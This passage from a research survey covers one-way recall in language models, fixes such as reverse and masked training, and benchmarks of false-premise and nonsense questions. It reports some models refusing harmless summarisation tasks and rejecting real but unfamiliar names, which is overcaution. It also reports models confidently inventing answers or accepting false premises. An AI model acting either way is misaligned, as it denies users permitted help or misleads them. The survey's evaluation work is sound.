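One-way recall can also lead a model to treat a valid question as flawed. Another commenter in the discussion asked ChatGPT what work had earned the physicist Ed Witten a 1990 Fields Medal, a leading mathematics prize. ChatGPT replied that Witten had never won one, but when the commenter asked who won the medal in 1990, it included him.

The first reply was a false rejection. ChatGPT could recall Witten when asked about the prize but apparently not the prize when asked about Witten, and it treated that failure as evidence that the premise was false. This is a single anecdote about an old model, but the same error could occur whenever a model checks a premise by trying to recall it. It also matters for experiments that ask a model directly whether a premise is true, as Lachenmaier and colleagues did with the positions of German parties. Researchers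 should ask both ways, because a model that seems to lack a fact when the question starts from one name may recall it when the question starts from the other.

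## Remedies for one-way recall and what they store

A model that learns "A is B" by next-token prediction gets no practice at producing A from B. Researchers have tried to fix this by changing the training text, the training objective or the model's design. Most of these remedies raise reverse recall well above zero. It is less clear whether the model then stores one fact it can use in both directions or a separate fact for each.

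### Training on reversed text

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text in its normal order and again backwards. For example, reversing the word order of the invented fact "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies" gives "Melodies Abyssal of composer the is Hawthorne Uriah". The model still reads from left to right, but in the reversed text it has to predict the composer after the title.

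Full reversal teaches the model to write "Hawthorne Uriah", which is little use when it has to answer in normal English. A better version keeps each name intact, as in "Abyssal Melodies of composer the is Uriah Hawthorne". Another version cuts the text into chunks of random length and reverses their order. In a test with made-up names, reversing every word gave 95.8% reverse recall for two-word names but only 2.0% for five-word names. Keeping the names intact gave 100% for both. Ordinary training gave 0%, although half the pairs appeared in both directions.

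The researchers also trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on sentences about invented people that put the name before the description. When the model was given a description and asked for the name, it scored 0% with ordinary training, 89.7% with the method that keeps names intact and 99.0% with the random-chunk method. When the training sentences put the description first and the model had to produce the description from the name, the scores were only 6.0% with names kept intact and 70.0% with random chunks. The method that keeps names intact still scrambled the descriptions, because it protected only names.

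The model seems to recall what it has practised producing when given the cues it practised with. Golovneva and colleagues also used 100,000 invented biographies that all began with the person's name. After reverse training that kept names intact, models could recover at least 97.8% of the full names from all six details in a biography, but almost none from the birth date alone. The name comes last in a reversed biography, so the models had learned to predict it from all the details together.

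The gains on real facts were small. A model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained from scratch on text in both orders, named a celebrity when given their parent 3.6% of the time, compared with 0.9% after ordinary training. Only 5% of its reversed text kept names intact, so raising that share might help. The method also uses computing time that could go to new text. On nine standard benchmarks, the reverse-trained models averaged 47.6% to 48.8%, while a model trained with the same amount of computing on twice as much ordinary text averaged 49.4%.

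### Hiding words and filling them in

Masked training hides some of the words and has the model fill them in from the words on both sides. One training line might be "___ is the composer of Abyssal Melodies", with "Uriah Hawthorne" as the answer. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) suggested that a related objective might avoid the curse, because the model can use what comes after the missing words.

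A left-to-right model can be trained in a similar way if each example contains the sentence with a blank, followed by the complete sentence. Training scores only the complete sentence. To predict "Uriah" at the start of the complete sentence, the model has to use the title in the version with the blank.

Diffusion language models hide random words throughout their training. This gives them practice with "___ is B", but a reverse question has the form "B is ___", with the blank on the other side. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* explains how practice with the first form can help with the second. In a one-layer model, a visible token B at position j adds this amount to the score of candidate A for a blank at position i:

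α_ij · Y_AB

Y_AB measures how strongly B supports A, regardless of B's position. The attention weight α_ij is the share of the blank's attention that goes to B, and it depends on the positions of both. Training on "___ is B" raises Y_AB, and the model uses the same value to fill in "B is ___".

Suppose there are four possible tokens, training raises Y_AB to 5, and all other scores are 0. If B gets 60% of the attention when the blank comes first, A's score is 3 and its probability is e³ / (e³ + 3), or about 87%. If B gets only 30% when the blank comes last, A's score is 1.5 and its probability is about 60%, still well above the 25% it would have after next-token training.

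This explanation assumes that position affects attention but not how strongly B supports A. To test this, the researchers trained one-layer models on sequences in one order and varied only how the models represented position. With ten-token sequences, reverse recall was 11.5% when the model added position to each token's representation, 43.1% with RoPE, a common method that applies position only to attention, and 99.8% with ALiBi, which adjusts attention by distance. All three models scored at least 98% in the trained order. A left-to-right model scored 0% in reverse.

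Larger models show a similar difference between diffusion and left-to-right training. The table gives their accuracy on reverse questions after further training on one direction only. T-REx is a collection of general facts.

| Model | Type | Trained from parent to child | Trained from child to parent | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion | 48.3% | 43.7% | 81.5% |
| Dream-7B | Diffusion | 50.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
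| Llama 3.1 8B | Left to right | 15.9% | 6.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Left to right | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | Left to right | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The theory explains a link between two names, but not how a model learns which relations are inverses. Y_AB contains no information about the relation, so the same link could lead a model to reverse a fact wrongly, for example by completing "Abyssal Melodies composed ___" with "Uriah Hawthorne". The researchers do not determine when that happens.

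### Adding bridging examples

Ma and colleagues kept next-token prediction and added no reversed facts. They added statements that are true of any married couple, which they call an identity bridge. For an invented couple, Alice and Bob, the questions were:

| Question | Answer | Use |
|---|---|---|
| The name of Alice's husband is? | Bob | Training, six copies |
| The wife of Alice's husband is? | Alice | Training |
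| The name of Bob is? | Bob | Training |
| The wife of Bob is? | Alice | Test |

With 100 such couples, a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters answered about 50% of the test questions, but almost none without the bridging lines. Results for parents and children were similar.

The second and third training lines don't reveal who is married to whom, so it is surprising that they help. Ma and colleagues' proof for a one-layer model suggests a reason. Under its assumptions, training favours the table of weights with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that tends to be lower when the rows of a table resemble each other. A simplified version for one couple has four weights, where x is the link the reverse question needs:

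| From | To Alice | To Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 without the bridge, 1 with it | 1 |
| Bob | x | 0 without the bridge, 1 with it |

Without the bridge, the norm is 1 if x is 0 and 2 if x is 1, so training, which favors the smaller norm, sets x to 0 and doesn't store the reverse link. Adding the bridge changes these norms to about 2.24 and exactly 2, so training sets x to 1 and stores the link.

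The proof also assumes that the model represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites. Ma and colleagues treat this as an idealized version of what a model learns from ordinary text, but it means their one-layer model does not have to learn the inverse relation.

The method is fragile. When the researchers replaced the second training line with the simpler "The name of Alice is? Alice", the model never learned to answer in reverse. The model can also learn to copy, answering "The wife of Bob is?" with "Bob", because copying the name after "wife of" works for the second training line. Reverse recall also fell from close to 100% when the names were single-token numbers to about 10% when they were three tokens long.

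### Predicting a person instead of a name

Wang and Sun changed the model itself to represent a person the same way in a question and in an answer. Given "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone", an ordinary model learns to produce the tokens of Mary's name. In their design, one part turns each name into a vector, and another part uses Tom's vector and the relation to predict Mary's. Training moves the prediction closer to Mary's vector and away from other people's. A later question about Mary's husband starts from the same vector the model learned to predict.

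Unlike standard transformers, this design could reverse facts about some people that it had seen in only one direction, after training on facts about other people in both directions. But accuracy fell as more people shared a first or last name, and it dropped to almost zero in some of the deeper models when 20 people shared each name.

Adding a very wide memory layer, which can store each name separately, improved the results considerably. Widening the ordinary layers to a similar number of parameters helped only a little, so the benefit probably came from keeping the names separate rather than from extra capacity.

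Wang and Sun acknowledge that they tailored the design to this task. The design depends on knowing in advance where in the model each person's representation forms. The memory layer is also built on the assumption that every name belongs to a different person, so a person with two names would cause problems. The results support their explanation of the curse, but the design is not yet a practical remedy for a general assistant.

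### One fact or two entries

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined what models store when masked training fixes their reverse recall. They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Example | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | Dax are fiercer than fep | 1,000 invented entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse |
| Nonsense Entities | Femp are more dangerous than glon | 100 comparisons between invented things |
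| Fictional Celebrity | Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time" | The invented people from the original experiments |
| Semantic Structure | Gruds are a type of abmes | 110 invented categories in a hierarchy |

The first dataset, from *Latent learning* (2025), states 19,800 facts in both directions so that a model can learn which relations are inverses. It states another 200 facts in only one direction, for testing.

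If "A > B" stands for a fact such as "dax are fiercer than fep", the reverse question is "B < ___", and the right answer is A. The three training objectives used these lines:

| Objective | Training lines for "A > B" |
|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | "A > B" |
| Masked training | "___ > B", "A ___ B" and "A > ___" |
| Next-token prediction with masked copies | "A > B", and each masked line followed by "A > B" |

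Ordinary next-token prediction scored close to 0% in reverse on all four datasets, and both kinds of masking did better. Coda-Forno and colleagues then repeated the training without ever hiding A, so that the model never had to work out A from B. They could do this on three of the datasets:

| Dataset | Masked training | Next-token with masked copies | A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
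| Nonsense Entities | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional Celebrity | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

On the last two datasets, the masked results come from BERT and the others from Gemma 3, a newer and larger model, so the first two columns are not a fair comparison of the objectives. The third column shows that the models had to be trained to recover A, because seeing words on both sides of a blank was not enough.

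Another possible explanation for the 0% with masked training is that a model trained this way cannot produce a name it has never had to fill in, whatever the direction of the question. In another experiment, the researchers never hid B, and the model could not complete even "A > ___", although B had been visible in every training line. This explanation is less likely for masked copies, because the model still had to write A in the complete sentence, even if it could copy it.

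To find out how the successful models stored the facts, Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded their internal activity just before the answer to "A > ___" and to "B < ___". They measured the cosine distance between the two patterns, which is small when the patterns point in similar directions. If a model stored one fact for both questions, this distance should be smaller than that between unrelated facts. Averaged over 20 facts, the two patterns remained far apart, and after masked training, a fact and its reverse were about as far apart as unrelated facts.

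Some distance is to be expected, because the model is about to give B in one case and A in the other. The two patterns could also be far apart but connected by a consistent step, just as adding the same vector can turn "man" into "woman" and "king" into "queen". The researchers tested for this by subtracting one pattern of activity from another:

Δ_rev = fact 1 − reverse of fact 1

Δ_2 = fact 1 − fact 2

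They trained a probe to tell the two kinds of difference apart. If reversing a fact always involved a similar step, the probe should succeed. For next-token training with masked copies, it did no better than chance when fact 2 was unrelated or shared only the relation. For masked training, it failed mainly when fact 2 had the same source, A.

These results suggest that the models stored each direction as a separate entry. How the entries are organized is less clear. The distances suggest that training with masked copies grouped facts by source more strongly than masked training did, but the probe suggests the opposite.

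The probe could detect only linear structure, so it might have missed a more complex connection. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) reports such a connection in models that can reverse facts. A bilinear probe represents a relation by a matrix M and scores two people, x and y, by xᵀMy. If M represents "husband", its transpose Mᵀ should represent "wife", because xᵀMy = yᵀMᵀx. In these models, bilinear probes scored above 95%, while simpler probes did about as well as guessing or worse. The two studies may disagree because they used different models and measurements, so separate entries are probably not the only way to store reversible facts.

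Editing experiments suggest that diffusion language models store the two directions of a fact separately. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, changed individual facts by adjusting the models' weights directly. Teaching the models a new answer in only the forward direction barely changed their accuracy on reverse questions, which went from 22.4% to 22.5% for LLaDA-8B and from 20.3% to 20.1% for Dream-7B. Adding a separate edit for the reverse direction raised these scores to 42.0% and 73.0%, respectively.

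These same two models could reverse many facts after one-directional training. The results are compatible because ordinary diffusion training sometimes hides the first name and trains the model to recover it from the second, which the forward edit did not do.

### Whether the right data can teach the rule

A better score on reverse questions does not show that a model has learned the general rule. After practising "___ > B", the models that Coda-Forno and colleagues trained could also answer "B < ___", which has a different relation and word order. They were not just associating the two names, because they never answered "B > ___" with A, which would be false, in the two datasets where the researchers checked. The models had therefore learned something general, but they did not learn to recover A after practising only questions whose answer was B.

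Ma and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that the right training data can encourage models to learn higher-level rules. Their model had to answer "Alice" during training, but never to a question containing Bob's name. It still gave that answer about half the time when asked for Bob's wife, so models don't always need the explicit practice at recovering one name from the other that masked training provides.

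However, each of the 100 couples had its own bridging lines. A model that had learned the rule should also be able to reverse a marriage after seeing only the forward fact, which could be tested by omitting the bridging lines for some couples. Wang and Sun's design passed a similar test, but it used an architecture built for the task.

Ordinary models can learn to apply the rule to facts in the prompt. Zhu, Liu and colleagues found that this ability appeared abruptly in small models once the training data contained enough consistent examples. Applying the rule to facts stored in the weights is harder.

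## Benchmarks of false-premise and nonsense questions

Tests of reversed facts measure whether a model can answer a sound question. Other benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the replies) consist mostly of questions that a model should not answer as asked. Scores on them range from a few percent to more than 90%. Much of this variation comes from how researchers create the questions and what they count as a rejection, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing both.

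### Real mistakes and altered facts

Some collections use questions that people really asked. CREPE (2022), the set of Reddit questions on which Wagner tested probes, includes one about how power plants store electric current, which they don't do. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *MultiHoax*, point out that CREPE mostly covers science and technology, and criticize (QA)², a 2023 collection, for including assumptions whose truth can change over time. One of its questions is when the fifth season of the cartoon *Steven Universe* is coming to the streaming service Hulu, and the right answer depends on the date.

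Researchers can make false premises with less work by altering facts according to a rule. Syn-QA2, from 2024, swaps a name in an existing question for another from the same Wikipedia category. For example, Roger Egeberg and Steven Galson are both in the category of American public health doctors, so one can replace the other. Shafiei and colleagues object that a swap like this may produce a claim that is merely hard to check.

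One benchmark is designed around false premises that become apparent only after several steps. One question asks which Iranian wrestler won the 125 kg freestyle gold at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried Iran's flag. The model has to work out that these were the 2016 Games in Rio, and then that no Iranian won that event. Claude 3.5 Haiku drafted the questions from Wikipedia pages, and human reviewers selected and corrected 700 of them.

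Each question comes with three plausible wrong answers and "I do not know", which is the only option marked correct. In February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it 46% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Pro 29% and GPT-4o 23%. Choosing at random would give 25%.

A model can choose "I do not know" without noticing the false premise, so the researchers asked models that chose it whether they had lacked the knowledge or thought the question contained false information. On this second step, Claude scored 23%, Gemini 26% and GPT-4o 25%. GPT-4o's second score is higher than its first, so the second scores are probably shares of the "I do not know" replies rather than of all questions. If so, Claude recognized the false premise in about 11% of all questions (0.46 × 0.23), and the other two models did so less often.

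The fixed options also prevent a model from giving the most helpful reply. Another question asks which assassinated US president had volunteered in the Illinois Militia during the Black Hawk War and seen a lot of combat. Abraham Lincoln served in that war but saw no fighting. The most helpful reply would name him and correct the detail, but the model must either accept the whole premise or say that it doesn't know. The benchmark has no valid questions, so it cannot measure how often a model wrongly rejects them.

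### Invented names

In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) ask models about things that do not exist, which avoids the need to check facts one by one. They invented 62,411 names. They made technical terms by joining parts of real words and putting the results into real terms. For example, "enteric" and "macromolecule" gave "entermolecule", which turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". They made names of events, creative works and places by combining a common phrase with a rarer one, as in "Battle for Wagner". They then discarded every name that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A web search on some of the remaining names suggested that 4.6% did exist, but excluding those did not change the findings.

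The main measure is the hallucination rate, the share of questions on which the model does not abstain. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" had happened, Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York. Six fairly small open models had an average hallucination rate of 16.2% when asked whether a name existed, and 33.4% when asked what it meant. Jung and Gonen suggest that models are more likely to make things up when a question presupposes that the thing is real.

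The table gives hallucination rates for several models on a sample of the invented technical terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When does it date from? | Where does it come from? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
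| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |

Presupposition cannot be the whole explanation. Questions about dates and places also assume the term exists, yet Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B did better on them than on the direct question. The scoring may be part of the reason, because a reply that gives no date counts as abstaining even if it treats the term as real.

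Questions about what a term means have a different problem, because people can often work out an unfamiliar phrase from its parts. One of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a drug that can cause skin reactions, and dermatitis is skin inflammation, so the phrase is easy to explain even if nobody had used it before. A reply that offered this explanation as a guess would count as abstaining, but one that stated it as fact would count as a hallucination. The 41.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash therefore probably overstates how often the model would mislead someone.

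Larger models and specialist models were not consistently better. Llama 3.3 70B gave a meaning for 50.9% of the invented terms, about twice the rate of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. On invented medical terms, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B hallucinated 47.2% of the time, compared with 90.1% for the general version. But a medical version of Mistral 7B hallucinated more often than the general version, at 76.0% compared with 66.8%.

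Jung and Gonen found that the three models that abstained most on invented names (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to abstain more on common real names, so some of their success on the benchmark came from a general tendency to decline.

Abstention on invented names was strongly correlated with abstention on rare real names (0.78), but only weakly with abstention on common ones (0.31). Jung and Gonen see this as an advantage because invented names can stand in for rare knowledge, which is hard to test. The pattern also suggests that the models react to unfamiliarity and cannot tell whether an unfamiliar thing exists. A model that abstains because a name is unfamiliar will sometimes reject real but obscure diseases or laws.

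Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which models abstained from answering, and found that 11 still contained false or invented details about related things. They also noticed that commercial assistants often did better after searching the web, probably because the search found nothing.

### Flawed passages and contradictory problems

Other benchmarks put everything the model needs in the prompt, so failures are less likely to come from ignorance. For RefusalBench, Muhamed and colleagues started with 100 questions that all the leading models they tested had answered correctly from a passage. Models then edited the questions and passages in 176 ways. One kind of edit produces a question about a company's "Mars division" when the passage shows that the company doesn't have one.

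An edited item stayed in the benchmark only if every checker model approved it. Requiring unanimous approval was useful because models approved, on average, 91.0% of their own edits but only 82.1% of other models'. A human expert later judged 93.1% of a sample from the single-passage version to be valid.

Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest refusal accuracy on single passages, at 73.0%. With several documents, its accuracy fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached only 47.4%. A refusal counted as correct only if the model also identified the right kind of flaw, so these figures understate how often the models detected a flaw.

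Muhamed and colleagues generate new items partly because models may learn the questions in a fixed public test. They give a bound for this. Suppose a test has n fixed questions, and the model's true score on new questions has drifted from its true score on the original kind by at most Δ. The probability that the measured score is wrong by more than ε is then at most

2 exp(−2n(ε − Δ)²)

as long as Δ is smaller than ε. With 1,000 questions and an allowed error of 5 percentage points, the bound is about 1.3% if there has been no drift. A drift of 3 points raises it to about 90%, and at 5 points it guarantees nothing. The fixed test might still be accurate in that case, but the mathematics no longer gives any reason to trust it.

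*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses maths problems that contradict themselves. In one, a library has 50 books. Half are in English, 10% are in German and the rest are in Spanish, but an added sentence states that 20% are in German. The first German figure gives 20 Spanish books and the second gives 15, so a good reply points out the conflict.

There are 1,200 such problems, each in three versions: the sound original, the flawed problem, and the flawed problem with an instruction to check the premises. A reply succeeds only if it identifies the flaw. Without the instruction, the best of 15 models, DeepSeek-V3, identified the flaw in 40.5% of the flawed problems. OpenAI's o4-mini did so in 4.0% without the instruction and 74.2% with it. Its low score without the instruction therefore mostly reflects its default behavior, not an inability to find the flaws.

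GPT-4o pointed out 11.0% of the flaws in these maths problems without the instruction and 57.4% with it. In the single-passage RefusalBench test, where the prompt listed refusal codes it could use, it rarely failed to refuse when it should have. The tasks also differ in other ways, but a prompt that offers refusal as an expected reply is likely to produce more refusals.

Models were best at spotting two statements that directly contradicted each other, and worst at noticing a mistake in a partial solution they had to complete. On the hardest problems, the best model objected without prompting only 29% of the time. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers used the original, sound problems to compare reply lengths but did not test those problems with the instruction to check premises, so it is unclear how often that instruction would make a model find fault with a sound problem.

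### BullshitBench

BullshitBench, created by Peter Gostev (petergpt), tests whether models object to nonsense phrased in professional language. *BullshitBench v2* has 100 questions, 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. Gostev used 13 techniques to write them, such as referring to a plausible framework that does not exist or applying a real mechanism where it does not belong.

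AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"* quotes one of the questions, which is how much of the variation in a company's quarterly earnings comes from the font weight of its invoices and how much from the colours of its financial dashboards. This is closer to a false-premise question than to "How much does red weigh?", because someone could in principle measure whether fonts affect earnings. A good reply would say there is no reason to expect a measurable effect.

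Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade every reply. Each gives 2 points for clear pushback, 1 for a reply that raises problems but still works with the premise, and 0 for one that accepts the nonsense. The benchmark averages the three grades. People usually quote the share of replies with clear pushback.

The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025, models from every company accepted nonsense at least half the time. Claude models then began to push back more than 70% of the time, and later more than 90%. The scores that Arena published in early 2026 show how far the companies had moved apart:

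| Company | Earlier model | Clear pushback | Later model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 43% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 12% | GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |

Most of Anthropic's gain came with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reached 79%. The best model from another company was Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, at 78%, followed by xAI's Grok 4.20 at 67%. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 13% and Mistral Large scored 2%. Model size explains little of the variation, since DeepSeek V3.2 is larger than Qwen 3.5. Arena concludes that companies can train models to detect nonsense. Such training most likely explains the large differences between models of similar general ability.

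Small differences in score are much less informative, because with only 100 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points in either direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower than its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 48%, but the drop may be partly due to chance.

Scores also depend on the choice of questions. In May 2026, Gostev added the chat version of GPT-5.5, which clearly rejected 34 of the 100 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. It clearly rejected only 8 (about 15%) of the 55 questions in the benchmark's first version, which were more general. These scores predate the strongest models of late 2026.

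### Detection or a style of refusal

Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the benchmark, argues that it rewards a style of refusal as well as the ability to detect nonsense. The grading instructions give 0 points to a reply that treats the nonsense as a metaphor and then answers, even if the model realized the words made no literal sense.

This is a fair point about what the grades mean, but it does not explain the gap between companies. Orbis recalculated the averages, giving 1 point instead of 0 to the roughly 6% of "accepted" replies that explicitly noted the problem. Anthropic's average rose from 1.352 to 1.364, OpenAI's from 0.769 to 0.782 and DeepSeek's from 0.428 to 0.483. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI stayed at about 0.58.

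A looser search, which also counted words like "metaphor", raised DeepSeek's average to 0.668, still less than half of Anthropic's. But models used such words more often when they accepted the nonsense than when they rejected it, so the words are poor evidence that a model detected the nonsense.

Orbis also examined why extended reasoning did not reliably help. In 25 comparisons of the same model at different reasoning levels, more reasoning raised the score in 8 and lowered it in 11. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive. Orbis attributes the result mainly to reply length. More reasoning made Claude's replies 47 characters shorter on average and other models' replies 155 characters longer, and models whose replies got longer tended to score lower. Graders are instructed to consider whether the answer outweighs the objection, which may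 put long replies at a disadvantage.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. Other models' replies are typically around 4,000 characters long, so 155 extra characters is a small change. The correlation between the change in length and the change in score was −0.379, which accounts for only about 14% of the variation. Causation could also run the other way, since a model that accepts the nonsense has more to write about.

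One of Orbis's own examples supports the benchmark. Without extended reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered that a supposed effect in a legal question was zero. With reasoning, it called the question "magnificent" and built an answer from several theories. Orbis sees deeper understanding in the second reply, but a reader would probably still believe that the question made sense. Orbis accepts that a safety test can reasonably judge replies by what the user would come away believing.

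The Claude grader gave Anthropic's models slightly lower grades than the other two graders did, by 0.045 points on average, so favouritism by that grader does not explain Anthropic's lead either. GPT-5.2 gave OpenAI's models grades 0.261 points higher than the other graders did.

A more serious limitation is that all 100 prompts are nonsense, so the benchmark cannot detect when a model wrongly rejects a sound question. The rise from Claude Opus 4.1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 could mean that the newer model is better at recognizing nonsense, that it objects more readily to any odd-sounding question, or both. Pairing each nonsense question with a similar sound one would help to separate these explanations. For example, the question about fonts and dashboards could be paired with one asking how much of the variation in earnings came from changes in price and how much from changes in sales volume.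 If Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered nearly all such sound questions, its 91% would be much stronger evidence that it can tell sense from nonsense.

### An audit that included sound questions

In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) used 150 sound questions as well as 110 false-premise ones to test an on-device language model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple makes available to app developers. Such a model usually has no larger system behind it to check its replies. They compared it with three open models of similar size.

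| Model | False-premise questions answered with an invention |
|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model | 69.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.7% |
| Ministral 3B | 7.3% |

Apple's model declined or challenged the other 30.9% of the false-premise questions, and it wrongly declined only one of the 150 sound ones (0.7%). Its failure was to let most false premises pass. This is the opposite of objecting to sound questions, the failure that BullshitBench cannot detect.

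Pandey and colleagues interpret this as a failure to recognize when a question should not be answered. The results also fit a model that recognizes many flawed questions but rarely objects. Its sensitivity, d', is about 2.0, close to that of the invented Model A described earlier, which objected far more readily. This estimate is rough because it depends on a single false rejection. The sound questions were also not matched to the flawed ones, so the model may have separated them by subject or wording.

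The comparison with the other models also needs care. It leaves out how often they declined the sound questions, so Ministral's rate might be low partly because it readily declines questions of any kind. Apple's model also ran on a laptop and produced its replies in a fixed format, while the others ran on a remote service. When the researchers repeated the test with more randomness in the other models' replies, Apple's model still did worst.

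A program graded the replies by looking for phrases that decline a question or challenge its premise. It may have missed corrections in unusual wording, which would make the 69.1% figure too high. To count as invented, an answer also had to come with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100, but every reply that did not decline met this threshold. On ordinary factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 and was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so a user could not have relied on it to spot invented answers.

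Although the same model rarely rejected questions wrongly, it refused to summarize 57 of 310 harmless emails, news items and other texts (18.4%), while the other three models refused none. Apple offers developers a more permissive setting for tasks like this, but turning it on made almost no difference.

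## Models that register a flaw and answer anyway

Apple's on-device model invented answers to most false-premise questions, but its replies do not show whether it missed the false premises or registered them and answered anyway. To reply well to a flawed question, a model must first register the flaw, meaning that its internal activity or reasoning reflects that something is wrong. It must then act on this rather than answer the question as asked, and tell the user. Extra knowledge may help a model register the flaw, but it will not help with the later steps.

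*How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) divides the task in much the same way, comparing how models answer loaded political questions with how well they judge answers to them. On one set of German questions, the small model Mistral-7B rejected the false premise in only 2% of its own replies, but it was right over 30% of the time when labelling replies as accepting the premise, rejecting it or unclear. Guessing among the three labels would be right about 33% of the time, and the labelling prompt spelled out the false premise. The gap is therefore poor evidence that Mistral-7B had registered the premise while answering.

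The accuracy of the final answer doesn't reliably show whether a model noticed a false premise either. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% of false premises in questions about the news but answered only 46% of the questions correctly. It sometimes identified the false claim in its reasoning but could not find the true one, or chose a wrong option anyway. Another chatbot often reached the right answer without mentioning the false premise.

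### Premises that supply a missing fact

A model may object when a question lacks a necessary fact, but accept an invented fact that fills the gap. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) gives the example of a passage about the Normans that omits the number of settlements they controlled. A model asked for that number replies that it isn't in the passage. If the question instead includes the invented claim that the Normans controlled 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants each, and asks for the total number of inhabitants, the model answers 4,800.

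Madiraju tested this with school maths problems, adding to each question a premise that the problem did not support. Some premises supplied a number the model could calculate with, such as a price, while others supplied a useless detail, such as a person's birthplace. For premises about a person named in the problem, the table shows how often four models flagged the question as unanswerable and how often they gave an answer. The same reply could count towards both figures.

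| Model | Flagged, useless premise | Flagged, usable premise | Answered, useless premise | Answered, usable premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85% | 55% | 37% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67% | 47% | 47% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 74% | 19% | 40% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 91% | 79% | 23% | 49% |

Models flagged the flaw 8 to 30 percentage points less often when the premise was usable, counting a second set of premises about people the problem didn't mention. In one problem, a model had to give a total in dollars. When told that Jones was born in Ohio, it replied that the problem contained no financial information. When told instead that Jones sold each item for $3, it multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42, without mentioning that the price had no basis in the original problem.

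Madiraju cautions that this may be fair conditional reasoning. The models weren't told to reject facts introduced in the question, so an answer of $42 could mean "if each item costs $3, the total is $42". The prices were also unsupported rather than false. And a useless premise makes the question impossible to answer, so the model can do little except object.

Two other results are harder to explain as conditional reasoning. When working from passages, models sometimes wrote that the passage stated the invented fact, which such reasoning doesn't require. Madiraju also changed a number in a chain of reasoning for Gemma-4-E2B so that the number contradicted the problem. When the change came late in the chain, the model recovered the right answer 34.5% of the time, compared with 97.9% when the number was missing. The model could evidently work out the number, but it usually didn't check one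 that was already there.

The results vary between models, though. On questions about passages, stating the missing fact instead of asking for it cut Gemma-4-E2B's flagging rate from 94.7% to 52.7%, while both Qwen models flagged at least 94% either way. A program scored the replies by looking for set phrases, and Madiraju checked only 40 of them by hand.

Accepting a price that the user gives is usually helpful. Accepting a number from a search result or another program is riskier, because nobody has asked the model to assume it is true.

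### Impossible engineering problems

Conditional reasoning is a weaker defence when the premise contradicts the rest of the problem. For *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 matched pairs of mechanics problems, each with a sound version and a flawed version that no physical state could satisfy. They checked every answer and flaw with two independent numerical methods. One pair describes a loaded beam resting on ground that can push it up but cannot pull it down. The loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm. A gauge shows this movement in the sound version, but in the flawed version it shows the end moving down by 2.84 mm.

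The prompt did not warn the 14 models that a problem might be flawed. Every reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". A model counted as declining if it chose "cannot solve" or withheld a required answer. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol declined all 30 flawed problems.

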